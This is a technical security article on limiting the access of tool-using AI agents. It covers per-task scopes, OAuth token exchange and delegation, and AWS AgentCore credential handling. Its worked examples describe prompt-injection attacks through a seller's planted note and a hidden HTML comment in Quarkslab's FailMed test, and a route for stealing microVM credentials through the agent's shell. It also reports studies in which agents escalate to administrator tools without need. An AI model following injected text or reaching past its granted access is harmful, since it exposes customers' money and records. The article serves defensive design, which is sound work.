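This method can miss rare operations. Suppose one refund in 1,000 goes to a customer whose card has expired, and the payment service handles these refunds through a separate path. A log of 300 refunds has a 74% chance of containing no such case (0.999^300). A policy based on that log would block the first such refund. Developers can reduce this problem by also reading the code, where the separate path should be visible.

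Logs also record operations that the task didn't require. This is a minor problem for a function with fixed code, but an agent chooses which tools to call and may call ones the task doesn't need.

### Agents that pick the stronger tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents use more privilege than a task needs. They used a language model to generate 544 scenarios, each with a user's request and six tools. Three tools had modest privileges, and the other three had more, such as administrator rights or a way around an approval step. Any of the six could complete the task alone. Two other models checked this, and human reviewers discarded scenarios in which a lower-privilege tool could not.

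The researchers then made the weaker tools unreliable. Each returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first call and worked on the second. The agent had five turns, and a scenario counted against it if it used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 mostly used a stronger tool after running into errors. It went straight to one in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35.

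In one scenario, a user wants to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent calls the normal enrolment tool and gets a message to retry because the gateway is briefly unreachable. Instead of retrying, the agent switches to an administrator's tool that enrols the student without the checks.

An agent fails this strict measure if it sees two tools fail and switches to a stronger one when a plain retry would have worked. Many human administrators would also switch. Real systems have outages too, and a log recorded during one can contain administrator calls that no task required. A policy derived from that log would make the extra permission permanent.

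Yang and colleagues found that instructing an agent to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating helped, but less so once the weaker tools had started to fail. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It cut the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9 to 6.7, but the model's rate of needlessly strong tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training models specifically to avoid needlessly strong tools worked better. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with weaker tools and penalized early escalation. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used a needlessly strong tool fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. But 27.0% is still a high rate for a model whose training scenarios followed the same design as the test. If the shop doesn't want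 the agent to use an administrator's tool, it should leave that tool off the agent's list.

### Computing the scopes for one task

Permissions computed for a single task can be narrower than a fixed policy, which has to cover everything a function may ever need to do. MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, computes permissions this way for an assistant that works in a user's own accounts, such as mail and calendar.

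It trusts the user's high-level instructions and permission decisions. It doesn't trust the language model, the text that services return, or material the user may have pasted into the request. It also assumes that each tool works as documented, for example that a tool for reading mail doesn't delete any.

MiniScope begins with the services' public documentation, which lists the methods each scope permits. If scope B permits everything that scope A does and more, MiniScope places A beneath B in a tree. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events permits fewer methods than the one for reading only the events a user owns, although its name sounds broader.

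When a request comes in, the agent drafts a plan, which is a list of the calls it intends to make. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. For each scope v, let x_v be 1 if the solver selects it and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of methods that the scope permits. The solver minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each planned call.

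Suppose the shop's payment service offered these three scopes:

| Scope | Methods it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| orders.read | read an order, list orders | 2 |
| refunds | read an order, send a refund, cancel a refund | 3 |
| payments.all | all 20 methods | 20 |

Ana's refund takes two calls, one to read the order and one to send the money. Selecting the lowest-weight scope for each call separately gives `orders.read` plus `refunds`, with a total weight of 5. The solver selects `refunds` alone, because it covers both calls with a weight of 3. Real services have many such overlaps. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are covered by scopes on more than one branch of the tree.

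This cost function is crude because it counts a method that deletes a mailbox the same as one that reads a label. The solver can therefore select a dangerous scope over a harmless one that covers more methods. Developers can and probably should substitute their own weights.

If the plan needs a scope the user hasn't granted, MiniScope shows the user a description of the scope and offers four choices: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow. The agent receives only a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credential if the call passes, so the agent never holds that credential.

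Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protection with a request to answer an email about an event. The agent has permission to read mail. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds this step to its plan. The new plan requires full access to the mailbox. A user who expected only a reply sees the request for full access and can refuse it.

The researchers tested MiniScope on invented requests to ten real services. They also asked five language models to choose the scopes from the same documentation. On average, the models' choices permitted between 1.04 and 2.19 times as many methods as the solver's, depending on the model and the kind of task. The solver's answer was the standard, so no model could do better than MiniScope. Still, the gap shows that language models are unreliable at a task that a short calculation can do exactly. The calculation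 and the checks added only 1–6% to the running time, whereas asking a model for the scopes cost about 6 cents extra per request when several services were involved.

A larger drawback is the demand on the user's attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a confirmation prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Over 500 requests, that would be 90 to 300 prompts. The simulation didn't test whether real people would keep reading the prompts carefully, and it's doubtful that many would after 200 of them.

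MiniScope also can't limit a call more finely than the service's scopes do. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no guarantee against a manipulated call that stays inside a granted scope. Once the shop's agent has the refunds scope for Ana's lamp, the seller's note can get the agent to use the same scope for order 73310.

### Hiding tools and checking tasks

Other researchers narrow access without relying on the services' scopes. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) describe risk-aware causal gating, which shows the model a risky tool only if the tool is the next step towards the goal and a trusted step has recorded a required fact, such as confirmation of an email's recipient. On a synthetic benchmark with injected instructions, the rate of risky calls fell from 25% under a filter that ignored risk to 0% under causal gating, for all seven models.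 Both numbers follow from the design, because a quarter of the tasks contained a risky shortcut that the other filter exposed and causal gating hid.

AgenTRIM also filters tools at every step. It keeps harmless tools available, but exposes a risky one only when the agent proposes to use it, and a second model then approves or rejects the call. In Betser and colleagues' tests, agents used about 25% of all the tools exposed to them, but 100% of the risky ones.

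*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing OAuth's scopes with PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of the task. The user signs the task text, and each service uses a model to translate the text into the calls the service should expect, including amounts and recipients. Ordinary software then compares the agent's calls with the expected ones and refers any mismatch to the user. PAuth let all 100 fully specified tasks through and stopped all 634 deviating calls. With the original, vaguer wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without an extra question to the user.

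A much simpler measure, having a language model list the permitted tools for each task, may provide a large part of the benefit. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) estimates from recorded runs that attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time with this list alone and 2.0% of the time with a full set of checks. Live tests are needed to measure how many legitimate tasks the extra checks disrupt.

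### When the attacker helps write the task

All the per-task methods depend on a description of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended, and the computed permissions will then include what the attacker wanted.

Suppose the seller puts a printed slip in Ana's parcel with a "return reference" to copy into the support chat. The reference contains an instruction to refund linked order 73310 as well. Ana copies it, so her request includes both refunds before anyone has computed a scope.

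MiniScope's solver would handle this request correctly but wouldn't stop the second refund. The refunds scope permits both refunds, so Ana would see the same prompt as for her lamp alone. The user can detect the manipulation only when the new plan needs a different scope, as it did with the deleted email.

PAuth gives Ana a better chance, because she reviews the text of the task. If the agent had found order 73310 in a file and added it to the task, it would also have highlighted the number for her to confirm. But Sharma and colleagues assume an unambiguous task and a user who reviews it carefully. Ana pasted the number in herself, so she would probably sign.

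Attackers can target the inputs of the other two methods. Iyer and Babu state that causal gating fails if an attacker's text can set the facts that unlock a tool. In their benchmark, reading an email can approve its deletion, which is safe only if the approval comes from verified information rather than the email's text. AgenTRIM's second model evaluates risky calls using a summary of the task so far, and that summary draws on what the tools have returned. In the shop, that would include the seller's note.

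Public-facing agents have a further problem, because their users can approve actions at someone else's expense. MiniScope and PAuth treat the user as the final judge of what the agent may do, which makes sense for a person's own mailbox or bank account. But the shop pays for its refunds, so Ana loses nothing by approving one for a stranger.

The outer limit therefore has to come from somewhere that text in the chat can't change. The experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) used a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model could neither write nor extend the list. That suits a fixed set of test tasks, but the shop can't review a new list for every chat. Progent, a policy system discussed in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), allows the policy to change during a task. A solver checks each change, and any change that would permit more than before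 needs approval.

The shop can apply the same rule by using the per-task scope only to shrink what a function's role already permits. If S is the set of operations that the scope allows, the reach of a call becomes P(f) ∩ D(f) ∩ S. An attacker who completely controls S can then restore the role's full reach but can't exceed it. For issue_refund, the role's reach still includes every order in the shop, so the shop should base S on a fact that no message can alter, such as Ana's login, which connects her to four orders.

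## Running the call with the user's own rights

Ana proved who she was when she signed in, before the model read the seller's note. A service role can't pass that fact on to the payment service, so the call needs a credential that represents Ana.

### Acting as Ana or for Ana

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of credential that let an agent act with a user's rights, one for impersonation and one for delegation. An impersonation token names only Ana, so the backend can't distinguish the agent's requests from her own. A delegation token also names the agent as the party acting for her.

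| Arrangement | Identity the payment service sees | Can it check that the order is Ana's? | Log entry for the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service role | support agent | no | support agent refunded 48213 |
| Impersonation | Ana | yes | Ana refunded 48213 |
| Delegation | Ana, with the support agent acting for her | yes | support agent refunded 48213 for Ana |

The choice between impersonation and delegation mostly affects the log for get_order, but it matters more for issue_refund because customers normally can't issue refunds themselves. Ana can ask for one on the website, and someone at the shop decides. Under impersonation, the payment service would have to either refuse all customers or let them refund their own orders. If it let them, Ana could refund herself at any time without using the agent. Delegation is better here because the service can require both that the order belongs to the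 customer named in the token and that the support agent is acting for her, so neither can issue the refund alone.

### How a token exchange works

RFC 8693 describes how a program trades one token for another. In the shop, the exchange for Ana's lamp would go like this:

1. Ana signs in. The shop's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, gives the application a token that identifies her and is meant only for the support agent.
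2. The model outputs the refund call. The executing program sends the authorization server Ana's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It also names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can include an entry, may_act, that names a party allowed to do so.
4. The server returns a new token and, normally, its lifetime in seconds. If it granted a different scope from the one requested, it has to report that too.
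5. The program attaches the new token to the refund call and sends it to the payment service.

The new token might be a JSON Web Token, a signed list of facts called claims. Decoded, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-1207",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "nbf": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367260,
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
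}
```

The issuer, iss, is the shop's authorization server. The subject, sub, is Ana's customer number. The audience, aud, is the one service that should accept the token, and scope is what the token permits there. The token becomes valid at nbf and expires a minute later at exp, both given in seconds since the start of 1970. The actor, act, is the support agent, and without this claim the token would be an impersonation token.

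The model handles none of these tokens. The subject comes from Ana's login, so nothing the seller writes in his note can change it.

The executing program should prove its own identity when it asks for a token. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone who steals Ana's token can trade it for others. Under the standard, a request that names two services and two scopes asks for both scopes at both services. That makes four permissions when the agent may need only two, so it's better to make a separate exchange for each service. The old and new tokens have no lasting link, so if Ana signs out, the new token may still work until it expires. This is a good reason to keep its lifetime short.

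If an agent passes work to a second agent, the new token can list the first agent inside the act claim so that an investigator can trace the chain. Under the standard, however, backends must base their decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information.

### From 200,000 orders to four

To protect order 73310, the payment service has to compare the token's subject with the customer who placed the order, as well as check the signature, audience, scope and expiry. If it skips only that comparison, it will still refund any of 200,000 orders, because the token's scope, refunds.create, doesn't specify an order.

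Let U be the set of operations that the shop permits on behalf of the signed-in user. If the backends enforce it, the reach of a call becomes P(f) ∩ D(f) ∩ U. Using the same count of operations as before, Ana's rights cover reading her four orders, refunding them and overwriting her own address:

| Function | Reach with its own role | Reach with Ana's rights as well |
|---|---|---|
| get_order | 200,000 | 4 |
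| issue_refund | 400,000 | 8 |
| change_address | 50,000 | 1 |
| search_orders | 200,000 | 4 |
| The whole agent | 450,000 | 9 |

When the refund call runs with the user's own rights, a manipulated call can pay out on only four orders instead of 200,000. At 35 euros per order, this cuts the largest possible loss from one chat from 7 million euros to 140 euros.

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how a single role containing a variable can replace 50,000 separate ones for DynamoDB, a database that groups records by a key. The agent's own role has no access to the table. For each request, the agent sends the user's signed identity token to AWS's token service and gets back credentials that last 15 minutes and carry a tag copied from the token. The single role's policy allows a read only if the record's key matches the tag.

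AWS's example uses the tag to separate a sales department from a finance department, so a salesperson's request can still reach every sales record. The same method works with other tags. If the shop stored its orders in DynamoDB under customer numbers, the condition would be:

```json
"Condition": {
  "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
    "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["${aws:PrincipalTag/customer}"]
  }
}
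```

AWS fills in the variable from the tag on the current credentials, so the same policy gives Ana access to her four orders and the next customer access to theirs.

Row-level security can enforce this in the shop's relational database, but search_orders needs some care because it accepts any SQL. If the database reads the customer's number from a setting that an SQL command can change, the seller's note could include an instruction for the model to change that setting first.

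### The other patient's record

Quarkslab, a security firm, built a mock medical assistant called FailMed AI to show what happens when a tool has more access than its user and nobody checks what the user is allowed to access. John Doe, patient number 1 in the database, signs in and chats with the assistant. The model can call a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's medical history.

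In the first test, John asked for another patient's history by number, and the assistant showed it to him. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) saying that the assistant could access only the signed-in patient's records, and the same request failed.

They got around the new line with an HTML file that appeared to contain data from a diabetes study. A hidden comment in the file said that accurate analysis required patient 2's full history and that the answer should include all of it. The assistant retrieved the record and printed it.

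The lab used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, so the test is weak evidence about how often current models would be misled by such a comment. Quarkslab's argument doesn't depend on the model, though, because the tool would return patient 2's record in response to any call for it, whatever caused the call.

Quarkslab therefore repaired the tool and proposed two versions. The first compares the requested patient number with the signed-in user's and refuses if they differ. The second is shorter, takes no patient number, and always looks up the signed-in user. When the researchers repeated the hidden-comment attack with the original weak prompt, the tool denied access. In the shop, only the first version would work for issue_refund, because Ana has four orders and has to indicate which one she means.

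Both repairs shrink D(f). If the query had run with John's own rights in a database that enforced them, it would have failed even with the original tool, whether John or the hidden comment had prompted it. The lab couldn't test this because it used SQLite, which has no user accounts, so the check had to be in the tool. A hospital with a larger database would be safer if the database checked as well, which would also protect the records from any later tool written without the check.

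### Why Ana's token shouldn't travel

A developer could instead use token passthrough, where the agent skips the exchange and forwards the token it received from Ana's application. The token would still identify Ana to the backend, with no extra request to the authorization server.

Suppose Ana's token permits reading orders, requesting refunds and changing her address, and get_order forwards it to the carrier's tracking service. Anyone who breaks into the carrier's system can then present the token to the shop's payment service and, if that service accepts it, act as Ana. If get_order first exchanged her token for one that only permits tracking parcels, the carrier would hold only the new token, which the payment service would reject because its audience is the tracking service.

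Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists further problems with passthrough. Someone with a stolen token can send requests through a server that forwards tokens without checking them. The backend's log may also show the wrong source for a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules date from July 2026. According to the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a program requesting a token must name the MCP server the token will be used with, and that server must reject tokens issued for anyone else. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token issued by that service's own authorization server, and must not pass on the one it received. In June 2025, the protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already described passing on tokens in this way as explicitly forbidden.

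These rules don't guarantee that a call runs with the user's rights. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and it specifies that local servers communicating through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. Even a server that follows every rule, including the ban on passthrough, could accept Ana's token, check it properly, and then query the order database with a separate token for a service role. The server could then still reach 200,000 orders.

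Forwarding the token is also not always a serious risk. AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* says forwarding can be sufficient for an agent that serves a single organization, if the token's audience already matches the service the agent calls. The shop might meet those conditions for a function with one backend, but not for get_order once that function contacts a carrier.

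### Replacing the token at the gateway

In November 2025, AWS added interceptors to its AgentCore gateway. An interceptor is a small program, written by the customer, that the gateway runs before a request reaches a tool or a response returns to the agent. AWS's *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors* recommends using them for what it calls the act-on-behalf approach, in which each tool gets its own narrowly scoped token.

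In AWS's example, a user's token permits reading orders and writing promotions. Under act-on-behalf, the order tool receives a token that permits only reading orders, and the promotions tool receives one that permits only writing promotions. Each new token names the user and has an "Act" field naming the agent, so this is delegation as RFC 8693 defines it.

AWS contrasts this with "impersonation", which it uses to mean passthrough, or forwarding the original token unchanged. In the standard, an impersonation token can also be new, narrow and short-lived, so AWS's warnings about impersonation should be read as warnings about passthrough.

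The sample code is worth reading carefully before copying. One sample checks whether the user's token includes permission for the requested tool. This would stop Ana from calling a staff-only function, but if she can call get_order, she can call it with any order number. Another sample copies the incoming token into the tool's arguments and forwards it. The accompanying text advises against forwarding the token unchanged and suggests a narrower replacement, but a shop that copied the sample would get passthrough.

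Since April 2026, AgentCore has been able to perform the exchange itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes the result as a token with the identities of both user and agent. The configuration determines whether the backend receives both. AWS's walkthrough for Salesforce, a service for managing customer records, sets the actor token to "None". Under RFC 8693, an exchange without an actor token can produce only impersonation, so Salesforce would presumably log the employee and not the agent.

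The shop couldn't use the built-in exchange without changing its design. AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* shows that the gateway can call a Lambda function only under the gateway's own service role. An interceptor could still add Ana's identity to the call after the model has produced it, overwriting any identity the model put there. The function's code would then have to get the token for the payment service.

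### What the seller can still do

With delegation and a check of who owns the order, the seller's refund fails. He can still use his note to request anything that Ana's rights allow. For example, he could tell the agent to change her delivery address to his, so that he receives her next parcel. The token for that call would be genuine, and the call would look to the backend like a customer changing her own address through the support agent.

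Jones and colleagues recommend narrow scopes and short lifetimes because delegated rights can be abused. A one-minute lifetime helps if someone steals the token, but it doesn't hinder the seller, because the executing program gets a fresh token for every call the model makes. A narrow scope helps only if the agent can't get the scope for changing addresses during a chat about a broken lamp.

The seller could also sign in to his second account and request the refund on order 73310 himself. He placed that order, so his rights as a customer cover it, but no token can establish whether he is owed any money.

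The problem gets much worse when the user has broad rights. Suppose Marta, the shop's database administrator, opens the same chat to look into Ana's complaint, and the agent reads the note. If the developer has replaced the functions' service roles with the user's own credentials, search_orders runs with Marta's rights and can read, change or delete every order and address. Its reach is then 750,000 operations, compared with 200,000 under its own role. If Marta also has full rights to the payment service, the whole agent's reach is 950,000 operations.

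Replacing the roles would therefore make Ana's chats far safer and Marta's more dangerous than before. The customers' rights add up to 450,000 operations across 50,000 separate chats, while a single chat of Marta's allows more than twice as many operations. The Supabase demonstration probably had the same problem, because the user was a developer who could presumably read the stolen tokens anyway. Running the query with his rights wouldn't have prevented the theft.

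### The user's rights as an upper limit

Michael Scott, chief information security officer at Immuta, draws a similar conclusion in an October 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants companies to treat agents as "lower-trust identities" that don't automatically receive everything their user can access. He argues that agents may find ways to complete a task that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, and that an agent handing work to another should pass on only the access the work requires. Immuta sells data access control software, so it has an interest in this view, but Marta's chat is a good argument for it.

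Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, seem to recommend the opposite. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they advise limiting each query to the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data. If a person can't get a record through the normal application, an agent acting for them shouldn't be able to get it either.

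The two positions conflict only if following the user's permissions means giving the agent all of them. Rittenhouse and Johnson's rule limits what an agent may do, so an agent that could do almost nothing would satisfy it. They also recommend denying every tool call by default unless a policy allows it. Scott demands that the agent have fewer rights than the user. An agent can meet both conditions if it may do only what the user's permissions, the function's role and the task all allow.

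In the notation used so far, the reach of a call is then

R(f) = P(f) ∩ D(f) ∩ U ∩ S

where S is again the set of operations that the task's scope allows. The user's rights, the function's role and the task each block something that the other two would let through:

| Attempted operation | User's rights | Function's role | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund Ana's lamp in her chat | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
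| Refund order 73310 in Ana's chat | no | yes | yes | blocked |
| Delete orders through search_orders after Marta asks for a clean-up of old orders | yes | no | yes | blocked |
| Change Ana's address during a refund | yes | yes | no | blocked |

The second row assumes the task's scope permits refunds in general, as most services' scopes do. The last row is the least secure because it depends entirely on the task, and an attacker may influence the task's description. The first two columns come from Ana's login and a policy written in advance.

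The sample token already contains most of what the payment service needs for this decision. It has the user in `sub`, the agent in `act` and the task's permissions in `scope`. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes how an interceptor can add such facts to a request before the gateway evaluates rules in Cedar, a language for permitting or forbidding actions.

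In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman proposes a broker that issues a credential for each task. In his example, an agent that needs to read performance metrics gets a read-only token that lasts 60 seconds, and it has to apply again before querying a database. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically. Moderate-risk requests wait for a person's approval, and the most dangerous ones require a person to approve them on the spot with a second proof of identity. The proposal is at an early stage, and Hartman also wrote the draft standard behind it. He gives no measurements of how much it would slow an agent down.

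### What it costs

The backends probably need the most work. The shop's payment service used to identify only the support agent, but now it has to identify each customer and look up who placed each order. Many older systems can't identify individual customers, so someone has to rebuild them or put a program in front of them that does the check.

Some services can't enforce the user's rights. In AWS's walkthrough, the agent searches a collection of documents labelled by department. AWS's permission system can't require the department filter on that search, so the agent's code has to add it, and a bug in that code would expose the other departments' documents. AWS suggests separate collections where stricter isolation matters.

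Token exchange also differs between products. agentgateway (2026) notes that Microsoft's Entra identity service doesn't support RFC 8693 and uses its own on-behalf-of procedure, which takes a different request format but produces a similar result. In a single-author draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) says that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent the party acting for a user. A company with several suppliers may therefore have to test each one to find out whether the exchanged token still names the agent.

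Every limit can block legitimate work. If the user's rights, the function's role and the task's scope each allowed 98% of legitimate requests, and their errors were independent, only about 94% of those requests would get through (0.98^3). Developers under pressure will fix the other 6% by widening one of the three limits. Widening the task's scope first is safest, because the user's rights and the function's role still apply.

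Finally, some calls run when no user is signed in. If the shop runs the agent every night to find lost parcels, the agent needs either a service role or a stored credential for each customer. RFC 8693 allows an authorization server to issue a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens after the user has left. Storing 50,000 refresh tokens to find a few lost parcels would be out of proportion to the task, so a service role that can only read delivery records is the better choice.

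## When the agent platform runs the call

Under platform execution, the agent platform attaches a credential to Ana's refund call and sends the call to the backend. The shop's application starts the chat and receives the answer but never handles the call. The platform therefore needs a credential for every backend the agent uses, or the right to fetch one. How safe this is depends on where the platform keeps those credentials and whether the model, or code it writes, can access them.

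### From the chat window to the payment service

AWS's AgentCore includes a managed harness, which is a ready-made version of the loop around the model. Each session, such as Ana's chat, runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that shares no files or memory with other sessions. Suppose the shop uses this harness and puts its four Lambda functions behind an AgentCore gateway. Ana's refund then takes five steps:

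1. The shop's application invokes the harness, presenting either its own AWS credentials or Ana's login token.
2. The harness assumes an execution role that the shop has created for it, and runs the model.
3. The model outputs the refund call, and the harness sends it to the gateway. The harness's role needs a permission called InvokeGateway for this.
4. The gateway assumes its own service role, which needs permission to invoke the Lambda function.
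5. The function's code runs under the function's execution role and contacts the payment service.

The model only reads text, so a credential can reach it only if a tool returns it. The danger comes from code running in the microVM.

| Credential | Who holds it | Can code in the microVM read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application's AWS credentials | the shop | no |
| Ana's login token, if the application sends it | the shop, and the harness during the session | assume so |
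| Harness's execution role | the microVM, as temporary credentials | yes |
| Gateway's service role | the gateway | no |
| Function's execution role | Lambda | no |

### A shell next to the credentials

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the microVM can get the execution role's credentials from a metadata service, the same kind of service that Unit 42 used in its Google Cloud experiment. The model can run such code through the harness's shell, a tool that executes typed commands. According to AWS's *Tools*, every session includes the shell unless the developer restricts the tools with the `allowedTools` setting.

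The seller could therefore use his note to tell the model to run a command that fetches the credentials and sends them to his server. The command could reach his server because the microVM is on the public network by default.

The sample role in AWS's *Security and access controls* would let him run any model on Bedrock at the shop's expense and read the agent's stored memory, which presumably includes other customers' chats. If the role also has InvokeGateway, he can call issue_refund with any order number, without having to persuade a model.

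The shop should limit `allowedTools` to the functions behind the gateway. This removes the shell and saves about 900 tokens per model request, because the request no longer includes descriptions of the built-in tools. However, the setting restricts only what the model can choose. A separate AWS operation runs commands directly in the microVM, so administrators should also withhold permission for that operation.

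The application should also limit what it forwards to the harness. A request can contain settings for the model connection, and AWS notes that one of them can redirect a signed request, including the session's credentials, to any address. If the application forwards everything the browser sends, a customer could set that address. The application should take only the message text from Ana and fill in everything else itself.

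AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends that an execution role have no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. A harness role with access to the order database would go against this advice, since Ana can't read strangers' orders. The harness doesn't need that access if the functions have their own roles.

When a developer creates a gateway with AWS's command-line tool, the gateway's role can invoke every Lambda function, according to AWS's *Authorization for the default gateway and target created by the AgentCore CLI*. The shop should limit the role to its four functions. AWS's *Set up permissions for AgentCore Gateway* also recommends separate roles for gateways that serve different purposes.

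### A key in a header

The harness can also contact an MCP server directly, without a gateway. Suppose the carrier offers parcel tracking this way and requires a key in a header, a labelled line at the start of each web request. The developer can write either of these in the tool's definition:

```
"headers": {"x-api-key": "8f2c91..."}

"headers": {"x-api-key": "${arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-central-1:123456789012:token-vault/default/apikeycredentialprovider/carrier-key}"}
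```

The first version contains the key, so anyone who can read the definition or its code repository can copy the key. The second contains only the name of an entry in AgentCore's token vault, and AgentCore looks up the key when the agent makes a call. A developer could publish this second definition without revealing the key.

Even with the reference, code in the microVM could presumably still fetch the key. AWS's sample policy for this feature lets the harness's role read the key from the token vault and from the secret store behind it, and any code in the microVM can use that role.

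A gateway solves this because the gateway's role needs access to the key, while the harness's role needs only InvokeGateway. Someone who stole the harness's credentials could track parcels through the gateway but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Both versions send the same key for every customer, so the carrier can't tell Ana from anyone else. Claude's connectors for organizations work this way when they use a static credential. According to Anthropic, an owner enters the key once, and Claude sends it with every call from anyone in the organization. Hiding the key makes it harder to steal, but a call can still do everything the key allows.

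### Getting Ana's identity through

Platform execution doesn't have to mean a service role, because the gateway can also send a user's token. AWS lists which credentials it can attach to an outgoing call, including these:

| Outgoing credential | Whom the backend identifies | Works with Lambda functions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's service role | the gateway | yes |
| OAuth client credentials | the application | no |
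| OAuth authorization code | the user, who has consented | no |
| OAuth token exchange | the user, and normally the agent | no |

Configuring a tool with OAuth therefore doesn't guarantee that a call runs with the user's rights. With client credentials, the application logs in as itself, so the call runs with the application's own rights, as it would with a service role.

With an authorization code, the user gives permission on the service's own website. Classmethod set this up for GitHub, Slack and Google Calendar, and the first tool call to each service returned a web address where the user could consent. AWS points out that token exchange avoids these interruptions because the gateway trades in the user's existing login token.

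For the refund, the shop would have to connect the payment service to the gateway directly instead of using a Lambda function. It could do this either as an MCP server or through an OpenAPI description (a standard file that lists a web service's operations). The gateway could then attach a token for Ana. The shop would have to move any checks in the function's code into the payment service.

The earlier steps also have to pass along Ana's identity. According to AWS, if the application invokes the harness with its own AWS credentials, the harness passes no user identity to the tools, and neither stored user tokens nor token exchange will work. The application has to present Ana's token instead. The same problem can occur between the harness and the gateway. If the harness signs a request with its own role, the request identifies the harness, so the gateway has no token of Ana's to exchange.

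The harness needs few permissions if it uses only its role for that connection. With OAuth, the gateway can identify Ana, but AWS's sample policy also lets the harness's role read the OAuth client's secret, so code in the microVM could read it too. If the shop has removed the shell, OAuth is the better choice for refunds because the payment service needs to identify the customer making the request.

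AgentCore also lets an application send a plain user number instead of a signed token, and doesn't check that number against a login. Anyone who obtains a role with permission to do this could ask for tokens in any customer's name, so the shop should avoid this option. AWS recommends it only for development or for companies that have already verified the user elsewhere, and advises denying the permission where every user has a signed token.

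AgentCore doesn't enforce which session belongs to which user, even with signed tokens. The application has to keep track of this, or a bug could put another customer into Ana's chat.

### One role for the whole shop

Bedrock can also execute tool calls more simply, without the harness. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side custom tools using the Responses API* (2026) announced this in January. The application lists a Lambda function in its request to the Responses API, an OpenAI-designed interface for calling models, and Bedrock invokes the function when the model calls it. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026) announced support for gateways, which lets Bedrock find the tools, run the model and execute its calls within a single request.

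AWS's *Server-side tool use* page listed two rules in June 2026 that were still there in September. A Lambda function must have the same roles and policy as the application that calls the model, or it will fail. For gateway tools, the approval setting must be "never".

Taken literally, the first rule makes separate roles impossible. The application has one role, so all four functions must have it too, and it has to include everything that any of them needs. Suppose the shop trims this role carefully, so that it may read orders, overwrite addresses and send refunds but do nothing else. Using the same count of operations as before:

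| Situation | Reach with separate roles | Reach with the application's role |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent, if the code has no bugs | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| search_orders | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| change_address with the SQL bug | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Credentials stolen from get_order | 200,000 | 450,000 |

The system has the same permissions in total, but the application now gets every function's permissions as well as its own, so a single mistake can do much more damage. A program on the public internet that only needed to call a model could now refund any order, and a bug in the chat page might be enough to lose that money.

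The rule also contradicts AWS's own advice to give each function its own role, which suggests that the page may be badly worded. The page says that Bedrock uses the application's roles and policy, so the developer needn't supply credentials. This could mean that Bedrock uses the application's permission to invoke the function, while the function's code runs under its own role. But the page also says that the function must have the same roles and policy attached. A developer can settle the question in a few minutes by giving a test function a narrower role and seeing whether it fails.

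AWS states the rule for Lambda functions that Bedrock invokes directly. The gateway avoids the problem either way, because the gateway's role invokes each function and the function can keep its own execution role.

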